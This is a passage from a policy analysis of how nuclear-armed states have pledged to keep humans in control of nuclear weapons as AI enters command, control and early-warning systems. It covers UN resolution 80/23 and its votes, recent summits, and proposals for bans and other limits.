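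In the same list, the three governments said they continue to set up procedures for "a deliberate process allowing leaders sufficient time to gather information" in a crisis. When a president has less than ten minutes to decide, this commitment is harder to meet than a commitment to keep a human in the chain of command. It is also hard to reconcile with launch on warning, which the United States keeps as an option.

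The Biden administration repeated the main promise in its Nuclear Posture Review of October 2022, but changed it to refer to a human "in the loop" and to cover decisions to end nuclear use as well as to start it. The Pentagon had defined "in the loop" in 2012 for weapons that need a person to select and authorise each target. A person "on the loop" can only step in to stop a machine that otherwise acts alone. These definitions work reasonably well for launching a missile but are little help with early warning, because a program that classifies infrared signals doesn't select targets.

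In February 2023, the State Department published a political declaration on military AI for other governments to endorse, with a nuclear clause that closely followed the 2022 working paper. The revised version of November 2023 left the clause out, so governments that endorsed it promised nothing specific about nuclear weapons. Most of them have no nuclear weapons, which may be one reason the clause was dropped. The "Blueprint for Action" from a 2024 summit on military AI in South Korea included wording similar to the dropped clause. The Arms Control Association says the United States, Britain, France and Pakistan endorsed the blueprint.

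US President Joe Biden and Chinese President Xi Jinping agreed on something narrower when they met in Lima on 16 November 2024. They affirmed that there must be "human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", and also talked about weighing the risks of military AI more carefully. The affirmation was important because it came from the leaders of two rival states, but it does not mention the information that leads to the decision or the steps that follow it.

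The next table applies this wording, and the wording of a 2024 US law, to four hypothetical systems. The answers are interpretations, because governments have not agreed on definitions that would settle them.

| System | 2022 working paper | Lima, 2024 | US law, section 1638 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software assesses an attack, an officer passes on the result, the president decides and crews launch | Allowed, if passing on the result counts as control and involvement | Allowed | Allowed |
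| Software sends its assessment straight to the president, who decides | Probably not allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| The president decides and a machine launches without crews | Not allowed | Probably allowed | Against the stated policy |
| Software retaliates on instructions the president chose months earlier | Not allowed | Disputed | Probably against the stated policy |

The last row is disputed. Lowther and McGiffin would count the president's peacetime choice of responses as the decision, but a critic would reply that software still has to judge whether an attack has happened. The Lima affirmation does not settle the dispute.

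### American law and the present administration

Congress put its own version in section 1638 of the defence act for fiscal 2025, which makes it US policy that AI "should not" weaken the principle that carrying out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons requires "positive human actions". The same applies to nuclear safeguards, the working of weapon systems and the validation of messages from commanders, according to *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638*, an entry in AGORA, a database of AI laws.

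Nextgov's *FY2025 NDAA angles to enhance DOD’s AI and quantum sciences capabilities* (2024) presents Congress's requirement for human action as a policy that Biden and Xi had also agreed on in Lima. However, the requirement applies to carrying out a decision to use nuclear weapons, while Biden and Xi addressed the decision itself. A president could comply with both while relying entirely on software for warning of incoming missiles.

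The section is also weaker than an ordinary prohibition. It is titled a "sense of Congress", a form lawmakers use to express an opinion, and its operative words are "should not" rather than "shall not". Officials can cite it when writing requirements for new equipment, but a court would be unlikely to enforce it.

Supporters of the provision in the FY2025 NDAA see the room it leaves for AI as one of its strengths. Encode, a campaign group that helped develop the provision, writes in *U.S. Sets Historic AI Policy for Nuclear Weapons in FY2025 NDAA* that it allows AI in early warning and strategic communications while keeping the final authorisation with people. Encode also calls it the first US policy on AI in nuclear command, control and communications. It may be the first such policy in statute, but the Nuclear Posture Review had promised to keep a human in the loop two years earlier.

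The defence act for fiscal 2026 contained nearly two dozen further AI provisions, according to *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026). Many are meant to speed up the Pentagon's adoption of AI, while others require the Pentagon to develop standards for using it. The act also requires an AI Futures Steering Committee of senior officials, who will draw up policy on matters such as evaluation.

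The Trump administration opposes AI regulation in general but has renewed the US promise about nuclear weapons. In its national report for the NPT conference in May 2026, it promised to keep a human in the loop "in all cases", both when staff inform the president and when forces carry out his decision to start or end nuclear use. This wording may be weaker than the Biden administration's, although "in all cases" sounds stricter. Biden's review required a human in the loop for every critical action, and the new wording omits the reference to actions. A government could read it as requiring one person somewhere in the process of informing the president, even if software did most of the critical work.

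Still, the promise survived the change of administration, which is significant. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that Trump has said the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. His administration could have dropped the Biden-era commitment on those grounds, but it renewed it in a report to other governments.

### Did the summits of 2026 renew the Lima affirmation?

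Trump and Xi met in Washington in September 2026 and again in Shenzhen in November. In Washington, Xi spoke of ensuring that "the development of AI is always under human control". A state could accept that general statement about AI without promising anything about who launches a missile. Trump was less interested in limits. He had posted earlier that he wanted to keep AI "exactly where it is", according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’*.

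The Trump-Xi summit produced mostly procedural results. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports the creation of the channel, and ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) describes a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with another exchange due in November. According to *‘Always under human control’* (Stan, 2026), China said the two countries could continue the dialogue and jointly prevent the misuse of AI. The dialogue could cover nuclear command, but agreeing to talk about AI risks does not renew the Lima affirmation.

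The Shenzhen meeting came closer. On 20 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions. *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne, quotes him describing the agreement in several ways. The administration prefers to call AI "super intelligence", or "SI".

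| Bessent's words | How far they reach |
|---|---|
| "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes" | Every military decision, though the wording assumes that AI makes some of them |
| AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions" | Major actions only |
| "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved" | The launch of major operations only |

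A nuclear strike is clearly a major military operation, so the understanding should cover it. The understanding is wider than the Lima affirmation, which concerns only nuclear weapons, but it is also weaker, because "involved" is a lower standard than "control" and the only public account of it is one official's spoken one. According to VOA, no written statement released after the talks included it. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, adds that neither government has explained how the understanding would work. According to China's account of the meeting, reported in The Straits Times' *China's Xi says US should do 'right thing' on Taiwan* (2026), Xi again called for keeping AI under human control, in the same general terms as in September.

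Vladimir Putin joined Trump and Xi in Shenzhen for a three-way summit on 19 November. In their joint declaration, published in Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), the leaders repeated that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought" and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. The declaration does not mention AI or human control. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reports that the leaders set no timetable for the dialogue, and that Putin said nobody would be forced to comply with the declaration.

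The leaders therefore could have put the Lima wording into a text that Russia would also have signed, but did not. This doesn't mean that China or the United States has withdrawn it. Bessent's account suggests that they haven't, and the American report of May 2026 contains a broader promise than the Lima one. But the two countries' clearest joint affirmation is still the one that Biden and Xi made in 2024. Trump and Xi were due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

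### The case for AI in support roles

General Anthony Cotton, then head of US Strategic Command, presented the American military's case for AI at an intelligence conference in October 2024. He said that AI would improve decision-making and that advanced systems could inform commanders faster, but that the military must never let AI make the decisions. Supporters would add that refusing these tools also has a downside, because an adversary with better ones could detect and assess an attack sooner.

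But commanders may use the time they gain to act sooner rather than to check the assessment. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that the Chinese military has sought to use AI to act faster than its adversaries. If both sides do this, neither side's leader gains time to think. Liao also warned that commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on machine recommendations unless governments clearly define which decisions people must make.

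Britain's promise allows for the use of AI. In its defence AI strategy of June 2022, the government said it would maintain "human political control" of its nuclear weapons "regardless of any use of AI in our strategic systems". It seems to consider the technology acceptable as long as elected leaders keep authority over the weapons. This protects the prime minister's right to decide, but does little to address the quality of the information the prime minister receives. The joint working paper, which Britain submitted the following month, fills part of this gap by also covering the "informing" of decisions.

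France cited the joint commitment again in its national report for the 2026 NPT conference, in a section on control over nuclear weapons and the decision to use them. The commitment is compatible with the interest in AI for warning and planning that Saltini found in French official sources, because the working paper calls for human involvement in informing a leader but does not rule out software that does much of the analysis.

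China emphasises human responsibility and preventing unauthorised use. In a November 2025 white paper on arms control, it said that humans must take "the ultimate responsibility" and that "all relevant weapons systems" must be under human control "to prevent unauthorized actions". On this account, the main danger is a weapon that acts without orders. China's wording would still be satisfied if software misled a leader into giving a valid order, because the order would be authorised and the leader would bear the ultimate responsibility for it.

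Russia makes a similar argument about responsibility but resists shared standards. In its comments to the UN on military AI, it called human control over weapons with AI "an important constraint", described several ways to exercise that control, and said that the person who decides to use force bears the responsibility. But it objected to putting terms such as "meaningful human control" and "explainability" into international agreements, because international law does not define them clearly.

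Russia is right that governments use "human control" for very different arrangements, but its own promise is no clearer. In its report for the 2026 NPT conference, Russia said that human involvement and judgement play "a decisive role" in the nuclear field, with strict oversight by the highest military and political leadership. Perimeter is meant for a war in which that leadership is dead. If Podvig is right that officers at a reserve post would then make the decision, human judgement would still be decisive, but the highest leaders could no longer oversee it. If Blair's account of a largely automatic system is right and still applies, Russia's statement is hard to reconcile with Perimeter.

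### India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea

India's Foreign Secretary, Vikram Misri, told the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva in February 2026 that "decisions regarding nuclear weapons will remain under human control". Read literally, this covers decisions to use the weapons and also decisions to move them or raise their alert level, which can worsen a crisis long before anyone considers firing. Misri did not say how much machines may influence these decisions.

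Pakistan's statement to the UN is more indirect. Pakistan noted that some states had committed to "meaningful human control" over nuclear use, said it supported the principle, and urged all nuclear-weapon states to endorse it. This is slightly different from promising to follow the principle itself. In the NPT, "nuclear-weapon states" also means only the five recognised powers, so Pakistan could be read as asking more of them than of itself. Its endorsement of the 2024 Blueprint for Action partly answers that doubt.

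Israel neither confirms nor denies that it has nuclear weapons, so a public promise about controlling them would be awkward. The Arms Control Association lists no such pledge by Israel or North Korea.

North Korea, by contrast, has a law that provides for an automatic nuclear strike. The law, passed in September 2022, gives the country's leader all decisive powers over the weapons, but if an enemy attack endangers the command system, a strike is to be launched automatically and immediately, following a plan decided in advance. "Automatic" may only mean that officers would fire without waiting for another order, and the law does not mention AI. The policy is still close to Perimeter in purpose, and arguably more dangerous, because a threat to the command system could trigger a strike before any nuclear explosion.

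| State | Pledge or policy | Date | Form | What it covers | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States, Britain and France | Human control and involvement | July 2022 | NPT working paper | Critical actions that inform or execute a decision on nuclear use | What is "critical" and how much involvement is enough |
| United States | Human "in the loop" | October 2022, renewed May 2026 | Nuclear Posture Review and NPT report | Informing and executing decisions to start or end nuclear use | What the person must be able to check |
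| United States | Positive human actions | December 2024 | Section 1638, a statement of policy in law | Carrying out the president's decision | Warning and advice |
| China and United States | Human control over the decision | November 2024 | Affirmation by the two leaders | The decision to use nuclear weapons | The steps before and after it |
| Britain | Human political control | June 2022 | Defence AI strategy | Britain's nuclear weapons, at all times | AI inside "strategic systems" |
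| China | Ultimate human responsibility | November 2025 | White paper | "All relevant weapons systems" | Software that advises |
| Russia | Decisive human role | 2026 | NPT report | The nuclear field in general | What "decisive" requires, and how Perimeter fits |
| India | Human control | February 2026 | Speech in Geneva | Decisions about nuclear weapons | How machines may inform them |
| Pakistan | Support for meaningful human control | After December 2024 | Statement to the UN | Decisions on nuclear use | Whether Pakistan binds itself |
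| Israel | None listed by the Arms Control Association | – | – | – | Everything |
| North Korea | Automatic strike if the command system is in danger | September 2022 | National law | Retaliation on a plan made in advance | Whether people or machines start the strike |

### What the promises are worth

These promises are easy for governments to make because few leaders want to give a machine the power to start a nuclear war. Outsiders also cannot inspect the software, so a state that broke its promise could probably keep this secret for years.

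A promise gives a rival useful information only if a state that planned to break it would be less likely to make it. As an invented example, suppose a rival thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that a state will automate its launch decision. If every state that would never do this makes the promise, and so do 90 per cent of those that would, hearing it reduces the rival's estimate only to about 47 per cent. If only half of the states that planned to automate made the promise, the estimate would fall to about 33 per cent. This is why the consequences a state would face for lying matter more than how reassuring its promise sounds.

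A government that secretly automates retaliation after promising human control loses some of the deterrent benefit, because the system deters an enemy only if the enemy knows or suspects that it exists. To get the full benefit, the government would have to contradict its promise in public. If Orlando is right, even an honest government gives up some deterrence by making the promise, because its enemies are no longer unsure whether it would retaliate automatically.

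A state can use decision-support software, such as a program that classifies missile tracks or ranks strike options, without having to announce it and without breaking most of the promises. The promises are therefore most useful against automatic launch, which few governments seem to want, and least useful against decision-support tools, which several have expressed interest in. Even with a human in the loop at every step, an officer could pass on a machine's false warning, a president could approve a strike because of it, and two crews could turn their launch keys.

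Other people can still invoke the promises. Pakistan cited other states' commitments when it urged all nuclear-weapon states to make the same one, and in 2022 Britain encouraged other nuclear powers to follow its example. Inside a government, an official who objects to a new system can cite a published policy instead of his own misgivings. A member of Congress could ask Strategic Command which people inform the president, what they can see besides the software's output, and how long they have to check it. The American promise about "informing" gives the member grounds for these questions that the Lima affirmation would not.

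The wording therefore matters even though nobody can enforce it. If China and Russia accepted the phrase from the 2022 working paper, they would at least have to explain how people control the information that reaches their leaders. But the Arms Control Association reported in July 2026 that the major nuclear powers were not discussing how to put the principle into practice. China, Russia and the United States could discuss this in the dialogue on nuclear risks that they promised in November, if it takes place.

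## United Nations votes and treaty conferences

Most of the nine nuclear-armed states have said that people must control the use of nuclear weapons, but each worded its own promise and can reinterpret or drop it. States without nuclear weapons then tried to turn these promises into a common demand at the United Nations. The General Assembly adopted their text, resolution 80/23, on 1 December 2025 by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions, but none of the nuclear-armed states voted for it.

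### What the Assembly asked for

Mexico led the effort and put forward the draft in October 2025 with Austria, El Salvador, Kazakhstan, Kiribati and Malta, and ten more states, mostly Latin American, later joined as sponsors, according to the United Nations' catalogue entry, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025).

In the preamble of the adopted text, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), the UN General Assembly warned that AI could reduce human control, distort the information leaders rely on and leave them less time to act, especially when deciding whether to launch. It also warned that the software itself could malfunction, let intruders in or produce false outputs. The Assembly feared that either group of risks could lead to accidental, unintended or unauthorised nuclear use.

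Automation bias is a tendency of the people who use a machine, as the Patriot crews showed in 2003, but the Assembly lists it among the technical limitations of AI systems, as something that affects training data and design. A government that followed this wording closely could test its software thoroughly without testing the officers who rely on it.

The resolution then makes four points:

1. The Assembly demands that people keep control and oversight of NC3 systems, "including those that integrate artificial intelligence technology".
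2. It urges nuclear-weapon states that have not yet done so to publish policies that affirm this principle and put it into practice. The policies should also say that such systems "will not autonomously initiate decisions on the use of nuclear weapons".
3. It calls for common understandings and confidence-building measures, to be worked out in the existing disarmament bodies and treaty meetings.
4. It puts the subject on the agenda of its next session, in autumn 2026.

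The word "including" in the first point extends the demand to every NC3 system, so it applies to Perimeter and to the kind of rule-based computers that failed at NORAD in 1980. Most of the debate about AI is narrower, and the ICRC's recommendation covers only AI tools. But the Assembly was more permissive than the ICRC, because it assumed that states may build AI into NC3 systems and asked only that people stay in control of them. Inter Press Service's *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Decision-Making* (2026) reports that the United Nations considers such integration an unacceptable risk, though the Assembly did not say so in resolution 80/23.

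It did not define "control" or "oversight" either, so a government could claim to meet the first demand with an officer who passes on a program's report but can't check it.

The phrase "initiate decisions" is also hard to apply. A warning program that triggers an emergency conference by sounding an alarm has arguably initiated a decision, even though people will make it. The sponsors can hardly have meant to forbid alarms, and probably had in mind a machine that starts a launch by itself, such as Lowther and McGiffin's proposed system in its automatic mode.

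The resolution is not binding, although it uses the word "demands". The second point is weaker, because the Assembly only urges states to publish their policies and asks them to report on the measures voluntarily and "without prejudice to national security". It also addresses "nuclear-weapon States", a term that may leave out the four nuclear powers that the NPT does not recognise.

Most of the nine nuclear-armed states have affirmed the principle in some form, but none has explained in its published promises how it puts the principle into practice.

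### The votes

Draft resolutions on disarmament go first to the UN General Assembly's First Committee, where all members can vote, and then to the full Assembly. The United States, Britain, France and Russia asked for recorded votes. The table shows these votes as yes, no and abstain. They come from *Draft Resolutions, Voting Results, and Explanations of Vote from First Committee 2025* (2025), a record kept by Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament group that follows the committee. The Assembly's own record has the same final result.

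| What states voted on | First Committee | General Assembly |
|---|---|---|
| Paragraph on the technical limitations of AI | 94–8–47 | 104–7–47 |
| Paragraph putting the subject on the 2026 agenda | 101–7–43 | 104–8–44 |
| The whole resolution | 115–8–44 | 118–9–44 |

States requested separate votes on a statement about how AI can fail and on a decision to discuss the subject again. No state requested one on the paragraph that demands human control, so no state is on record as opposing that demand in itself.

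The eight opponents in committee were Argentina, Burundi, France, Israel, North Korea, Russia, Britain and the United States. The Central African Republic joined them in the Assembly. China, India and Pakistan abstained.

Fewer states opposed the resolution on AI than usually oppose resolutions on nuclear disarmament. On the same day, the Assembly adopted its yearly resolution in support of the TPNW, the treaty that bans nuclear weapons, by 119 votes to 45, with 12 abstentions. Almost the same number voted for the AI resolution, but at least 36 of the 45 states that opposed the TPNW resolution did not vote against it. Many of them are presumably American allies who rely on US nuclear weapons for their defence and did not want to vote against human control of them. Bjertén and Varella (2025), however, write in *A New World Order Requires Bold Action*, an editorial for Reaching Critical Will,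 that the votes of the nuclear-armed states and some of their allies signal "grave danger".

### Why states that promise human control withheld support

Maÿlis Mennesson and Manoj Harjani summarise the reasons the nuclear powers gave in a January 2026 paper for RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore.

France, Britain and the United States said they could not support a text that did not reflect the potential benefits of AI for NC3. The text does omit these benefits, and mentions opportunities only for disarmament, such as helping inspectors verify it. But it doesn't require anyone to give up these benefits. The United States could use machine learning to classify missile tracks, as Chris McGuire wants, and still comply, as long as people kept control and oversight.

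Braulio Fausto, a Mexican diplomat at the UN, acknowledged in November 2026 that AI could process data faster and identify threats more accurately, according to *Experts Warn Against AI Risks, Rising Defense Budgets on Nuclear Weapons* (Karim, 2026). His main worry was that fast machines would leave people less time to deliberate and defuse a crisis. The sponsors might therefore have accepted a sentence about AI's benefits, though it is unclear whether it would have changed any votes.

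Russia called the discussion premature because the nuclear-weapon states had not yet had it among themselves. This argument has since weakened. According to the Arms Control Association, the major nuclear powers were still not discussing how to put human control into practice in July 2026, and other states could wait indefinitely for them to begin.

Pakistan argued that the text was too narrow, since AI creates nuclear risks outside NC3. This is the most substantial objection, because software that tracks an enemy's launchers in peacetime may not be part of any nuclear command system. Pakistan also complained that the resolution overlooked differences in how nuclear-armed states run their systems and how much they disclose. A small nuclear power that relies on secrecy to protect its weapons has reason to be wary of a request to publish its policies.

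China abstained, and RSIS describes its reasons as similar to those of the other nuclear-weapon states. India also explained its vote. Reaching Critical Will does not list Israel or North Korea among the states that explained their votes.

Another vote on the same day provides a check on these explanations. The Assembly adopted a resolution on military AI in general, proposed by the Netherlands and South Korea, by 167 votes to 5, with 5 abstentions. The United Nations press release *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* lists the states that opposed each resolution and those that abstained on the general one.

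| State | AI in nuclear command and control | Military AI in general |
|---|---|---|
| United States, Russia, Israel, North Korea | Against | Against |
| France, Britain | Against | Neither opposed nor abstained |
| China, India, Pakistan | Abstained | Neither opposed nor abstained |

The choice of forum explains much of the United States' position. It voted for the general resolution in 2024, under Biden, but in 2025 it said that trying to settle the future of AI at the UN would be "a gross violation of national sovereignty". It also warned of a "global governance regime" with central control over a critical technology and over American forces. A government with this view would probably reject almost any UN text on military AI, regardless of its provisions on nuclear weapons.

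Russia objected to the general resolution on other grounds. According to an automatic transcript, UN Transcripts' *First Committee, 25th plenary meeting* (2025), its delegate said the text promoted an exclusively Western idea of "responsible use" and exaggerated the risks of AI. He was convinced that AI in weapon systems could make errors less likely. He wanted states to discuss the subject in the UN Disarmament Commission, where doing so would cost nothing extra.

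France and Britain did not oppose UN talks on military AI, and in 2024 both had endorsed a summit document in South Korea with a clause on human control over nuclear use. They objected only when the Assembly took up their nuclear systems, so dislike of the forum can't explain their votes. The missing benefits may be the whole reason, but RSIS also points to the expectations that even a non-binding resolution can create about how states should behave. A government can word its own promise to suit its plans, but if the Assembly sets a standard, 118 other governments can ask whether it has met it.

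The sponsors also tied the subject to disarmament. The first three points all include the phrase "pending the total elimination of nuclear weapons", so a yes vote would have endorsed human control as a temporary measure on the way to abolition. France and Britain regularly vote against texts that press for abolition, and they could sincerely want people to control their weapons but still refuse to say so in those terms.

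The General Assembly asked the nuclear powers to confirm publicly, with an exemption for national security, what most of them had already said, and they did not support the request. Their votes are better evidence of the limits of their promises than of any plan to automate a launch.

In the preamble, the Assembly took note of the 2022 commitment to human control but attributed it only to France and Britain, although the United States had made it with them. It mentioned the United States only for the narrower affirmation that Biden and Xi made in Lima. The sponsors may have doubted whether the Trump administration still stood by the broader commitment, which it did not renew until May 2026, in a report to other NPT members.

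### Talks without the United States

The general resolution led to the first UN meeting devoted to military AI, held in Geneva from 15 to 17 June 2026. Governments and private organisations discussed a report that the Secretary-General had published a year earlier. The ICRC had written its submission on decision-support tools for that report. Klare (2026), in *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain*, reports that most of the discussion was about conventional war. Some participants warned that AI in nuclear command and control could cause escalation, and many said that people, not machines, must decide whether to use nuclear weapons. The United States did not attend.

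The meeting was an "informal exchange" and could not bind anyone. The Netherlands had told the First Committee that it wanted a gradual process with no fixed endpoint, so that states still working out their policies could keep up. This approach helped win 167 votes, but it also lets a state take part for years without accepting any limit.

American opposition hardened over the year. At the Security Council in September 2026, the US representative rejected global governance of AI and the "shifting of responsibility to international organisations" (translated), according to *Россия добилась принятия в ООН своей резолюции о развитии ИИ* (2026), a report by the Russian technology outlet CNews. China called for restrictions and close cooperation, and its ambassador, Fu Cong, said that the opposing view would help some major powers preserve their technological lead. However, China had abstained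 when the General Assembly voted on AI in nuclear command and control.

In November 2026, another Assembly committee adopted a Russian resolution on AI by 79 votes to 57, with 42 abstentions. The resolution, which North Korea helped write, calls for wider access to the technology and warns against a monopoly by a few companies and states. It expressly excludes military uses. Russia has promoted UN principles for AI in general while opposing both of the Assembly's 2025 texts on military AI.

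The nuclear item returned to the agenda in the session that opened in September 2026. On 19 October, India told the First Committee that AI in nuclear command and control "raises real questions" and that humans should take the decision to use nuclear weapons, according to *India Pushes For "Human-in-the-Loop" AI Controls and Legal No-First-Use Pledges* (News India Times, 2026). This position is close to the Assembly's and firmer than India's abstention might suggest, but it covers only the decision to use the weapons, while the Assembly's demand covers the whole command and control system.

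By early December 2026, there was no clear public record of a successor to resolution 80/23. The Assembly had placed the subject on its agenda for one session only, which allowed states to propose a new resolution but did not oblige them to. Unless states renew the item, they will lose the regular occasion for discussion that RSIS considers the resolution's main achievement. *The UNGA Blueprint on AI in NC3* (2026), a sceptical April commentary from the Indian think tank ORF, described the resolution as a cautious step towards reducing risk, limited by rivalry, uneven commitments and the divide between states with and without nuclear weapons.

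### The summits on responsible military AI

Outside the UN, governments have met at a series of summits on the responsible use of AI by armed forces. The summit documents are voluntary, which makes it easier to agree on strong wording because a state that dislikes the text can decline to endorse it.

The Blueprint for Action from the 2024 summit in South Korea contains the strongest nuclear language of the series so far, because it borrowed from the 2022 promise by the United States, Britain and France. But the Arms Control Association does not list China or Russia among the nuclear-armed states that endorsed it. Russia has complained that the summits are not inclusive and objected when the Assembly mentioned them in its general resolution.

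The next summit, in A Coruña, Spain, in 2026, ended with a document called "Pathways to Action". Heise online's *Artificial Intelligence* describes practical recommendations in it that apply to armed forces in general. Under these recommendations, states should make sure their policies comply with international law, assess a system's risks before deploying it, and document how decisions are made when automated weapons are in use, so that they can establish afterwards who was responsible.

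Some of this would be more useful for early warning than another general promise of human control. An assessment before deployment could show whether two sensors depend on the same software. Records of false alarms could show whether officers question the program's output less as its track record improves. However, records do nothing to prevent a mistaken launch, and the people who would review them may not survive one. A further summit is planned for Nairobi in April 2027.

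*Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin 2026), a chapter in the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's yearbook, notes that AI appeared on the agendas of many intergovernmental bodies in 2025, inside and outside the UN. A drawback of having many forums is that Russia and the United States can each favour human control of nuclear command and control in principle but avoid the meetings where others would ask for details. Russia can say that the nuclear powers should discuss the subject among themselves first, and the United States can say that it does not belong at the UN.

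### Two treaty conferences

The NPT is the only nuclear weapons treaty that includes both the five recognised nuclear powers and most of the states without nuclear weapons. Its members hold a review conference every few years. In their reports for the 2026 conference, the United States, Russia and France all made statements about human control or involvement. A joint document could have turned these into a shared commitment, but the conference required consensus and ended in May without reaching it. The national statements therefore remain separate promises in different words. A Japanese-led resolution that the First Committee adopted in October refers to the conference's failure, according to Jiji Press' *U.N. Panel Adopts Japan-Led Nuke Abolition Resolution* (2026).

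The TPNW's first review conference closed in New York on 4 December 2026. Its members were able to agree on a text aimed at the nuclear-armed states, but all nine of those states boycotted the conference. According to an Associated Press report carried by the television station WPXI, the treaty had 75 parties, and 26 states that had signed but not ratified it also attended, along with 46 observers.

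In their declaration, the parties warned that AI and other new technologies in "nuclear command, control, communication and early warning systems" could increase the risks from nuclear weapons. They called on nuclear-armed states to ensure human control. The explicit mention of early warning improves on resolution 80/23 because it makes it harder to argue that warning software is a separate matter.

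In the Associated Press account, the parties asked only for human control over systems that use AI, whereas the ICRC wants AI decision support kept out of them altogether. These governments should be the easiest to persuade of a complete exclusion, because they support the abolition of nuclear weapons, as the ICRC does, and have no warning systems to protect. If even they ask only for human control, the ICRC would have to do much more to persuade the governments that own the weapons.

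## Proposals for keeping nuclear use under human control

Governments that ask for human control of nuclear weapons rarely say what engineers, officers and leaders should do to achieve it. Researchers, campaigners and retired officers have made more specific proposals. Some would restrict the software, some would change how people test and use it, and others would give leaders more time to decide.

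### A ban on launches decided by machines

The narrowest proposal would forbid letting a machine start a nuclear launch. In spring 2023, Senator Ed Markey and Representative Ted Lieu introduced the Block Nuclear Launch by Autonomous Artificial Intelligence Act. It would bar the US government from spending money "to launch a nuclear weapon using an autonomous weapons system", as quoted by Su and colleagues. Congress has not passed it. A spending ban would bind officials more firmly than section 1638, the policy statement Congress adopted in 2024.

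The bill would rule out automatic retaliation of the kind Lowther and McGiffin propose, but it would not stop a program from giving the president a false warning of attack. A paper from the John Quincy Adams Society (2025), an American foreign policy group, describes the bill as requiring human oversight of every process that informs or executes a launch. The spending ban is narrower. It covers launching a nuclear weapon, or selecting or engaging targets for a launch, without meaningful human control. It does not cover attack warnings.

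The paper recommends the bill as a way to build confidence with China before harder negotiations. Congress would have to repeal such a law in public, so China would probably notice if the United States reversed the policy. China could not check whether the Pentagon obeyed the law, though members of Congress with security clearances could.

In October 2025, Su and colleagues at the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) suggested an international ban on autonomous nuclear weapon systems. An autonomous drone with a nuclear warhead could go astray or lose contact with its operators even if a person had properly ordered its launch. Russia is reportedly developing such a weapon, an underwater drone called Poseidon. The ban might have to cover every vehicle that can carry either nuclear or conventional weapons, because a state could otherwise claim that a nuclear drone was conventional.

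The SIPRI researchers present the ban as an achievable early step, because no state is thought to operate an autonomous nuclear system yet. But they consider blanket bans on military capabilities unlikely while states hope those capabilities will give them an advantage. The ban might also require Russia to give up or redesign Poseidon. Inspectors could count drones, but an autonomous drone can look the same as a remotely controlled one.

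There is some reason to agree on a ban early. Sergei Karakaev, who commands Russia's Strategic Rocket Forces, said in December 2024 that replacing a human in the decision to use nuclear weapons was "currently impractical" because the technology had not yet been fully studied. Further study could remove that objection.

AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) argues that the fear of AI launching weapons has led researchers and policymakers to neglect more realistic threats. Some officials from states without nuclear weapons say privately that they worry insisting on human control could make a human decision to use nuclear weapons seem legitimate. According to Su and colleagues, doubts among such officials led the United States to drop the nuclear clause from its 2023 declaration on military AI.

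### Restrictions on warning and advice

John Shanahan, the former head of the Pentagon's AI centre, raised a similar concern about priorities in a September 2026 speech, *Lt. Gen Jack Shanahan Remarks on Mitigating the Risks of AI Integration* (Shanahan, 2026). He said that the most consequential risks might come from AI shaping what commanders believe and speeding up their decisions, rather than from giving it authority over weapons. A ban on machine launches would not reduce those risks.

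The ICRC's proposal to exclude all AI decision support goes furthest. In *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026), Daryl Kimball, director of the Arms Control Association, proposes narrower limits. He would let AI assist early warning but not select targets for nuclear war plans. He would also keep it out of "adaptive targeting", in which algorithms give leaders strike options during a war.

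The ban on adaptive targeting would stop software from offering a president strikes that no planner or lawyer had reviewed. The ban on AI in peacetime target selection is harder to justify, because planners have months to check the results. Neither ban would stop a false alarm, and a rival could not tell whether a person or a program had chosen a target.

Opponents of broad exclusions of AI want to compare it with the help a president has now. New Paradigms Forum's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weaponry* argues that a president with only a few minutes to decide might choose more carefully if a tool could estimate the military effects and civilian harm of several options. Scharre and Depp wrote in War on the Rocks' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Stability* that AI could improve early warning and make second-strike forces more resilient if states used it properly. In a report for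 the Nuclear Threat Initiative, Shaw, Williams and colleagues (2025) also list greater confidence in warnings as an opportunity.

These are good arguments against excluding every tool. But the argument about the president depends on the assumption that his deadline is fixed. New Paradigms Forum accepts that he might decide better with experienced advisers and hours or days to think. He could have both if he did not plan to launch on warning.

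It is also difficult to draw the boundary of any exclusion. According to Shanahan's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (2025), the US Air Force alone owns more than 100 NC3 systems, and a vast number of conventional systems feed or could feed into the nuclear ones. Shanahan therefore wants American leaders to require disclosure whenever generative AI, such as a language model, contributed to an assessment that supports nuclear options.

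Labelling reports prepared with AI would help a president who might otherwise rely on AI without knowing it. But this depends on every analyst along the way disclosing AI use honestly, and the label could disappear when someone summarises a summary. Labelling would not cover a program that classifies missile tracks, which is a different kind of AI. If almost every report carried the label, readers might stop paying attention to it.

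### Common rules for the nuclear powers

Experts from the five nuclear powers recognised by the NPT discussed AI and other nuclear risks in a series of meetings between 2022 and 2024. The Future of Life Institute's *Framework for Responsible Use of AI in the Nuclear Domain* (2025), written with the Strategic Foresight Group, a think tank in Mumbai, draws on these meetings. Its main proposals are:

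- using AI only to support human decisions, with an "air gap" between launch command and the systems for warning and advice
- a second source of information wherever AI based on probabilities detects threats
- no cyberattacks on other states' NC3 and no deliberate corruption of their data
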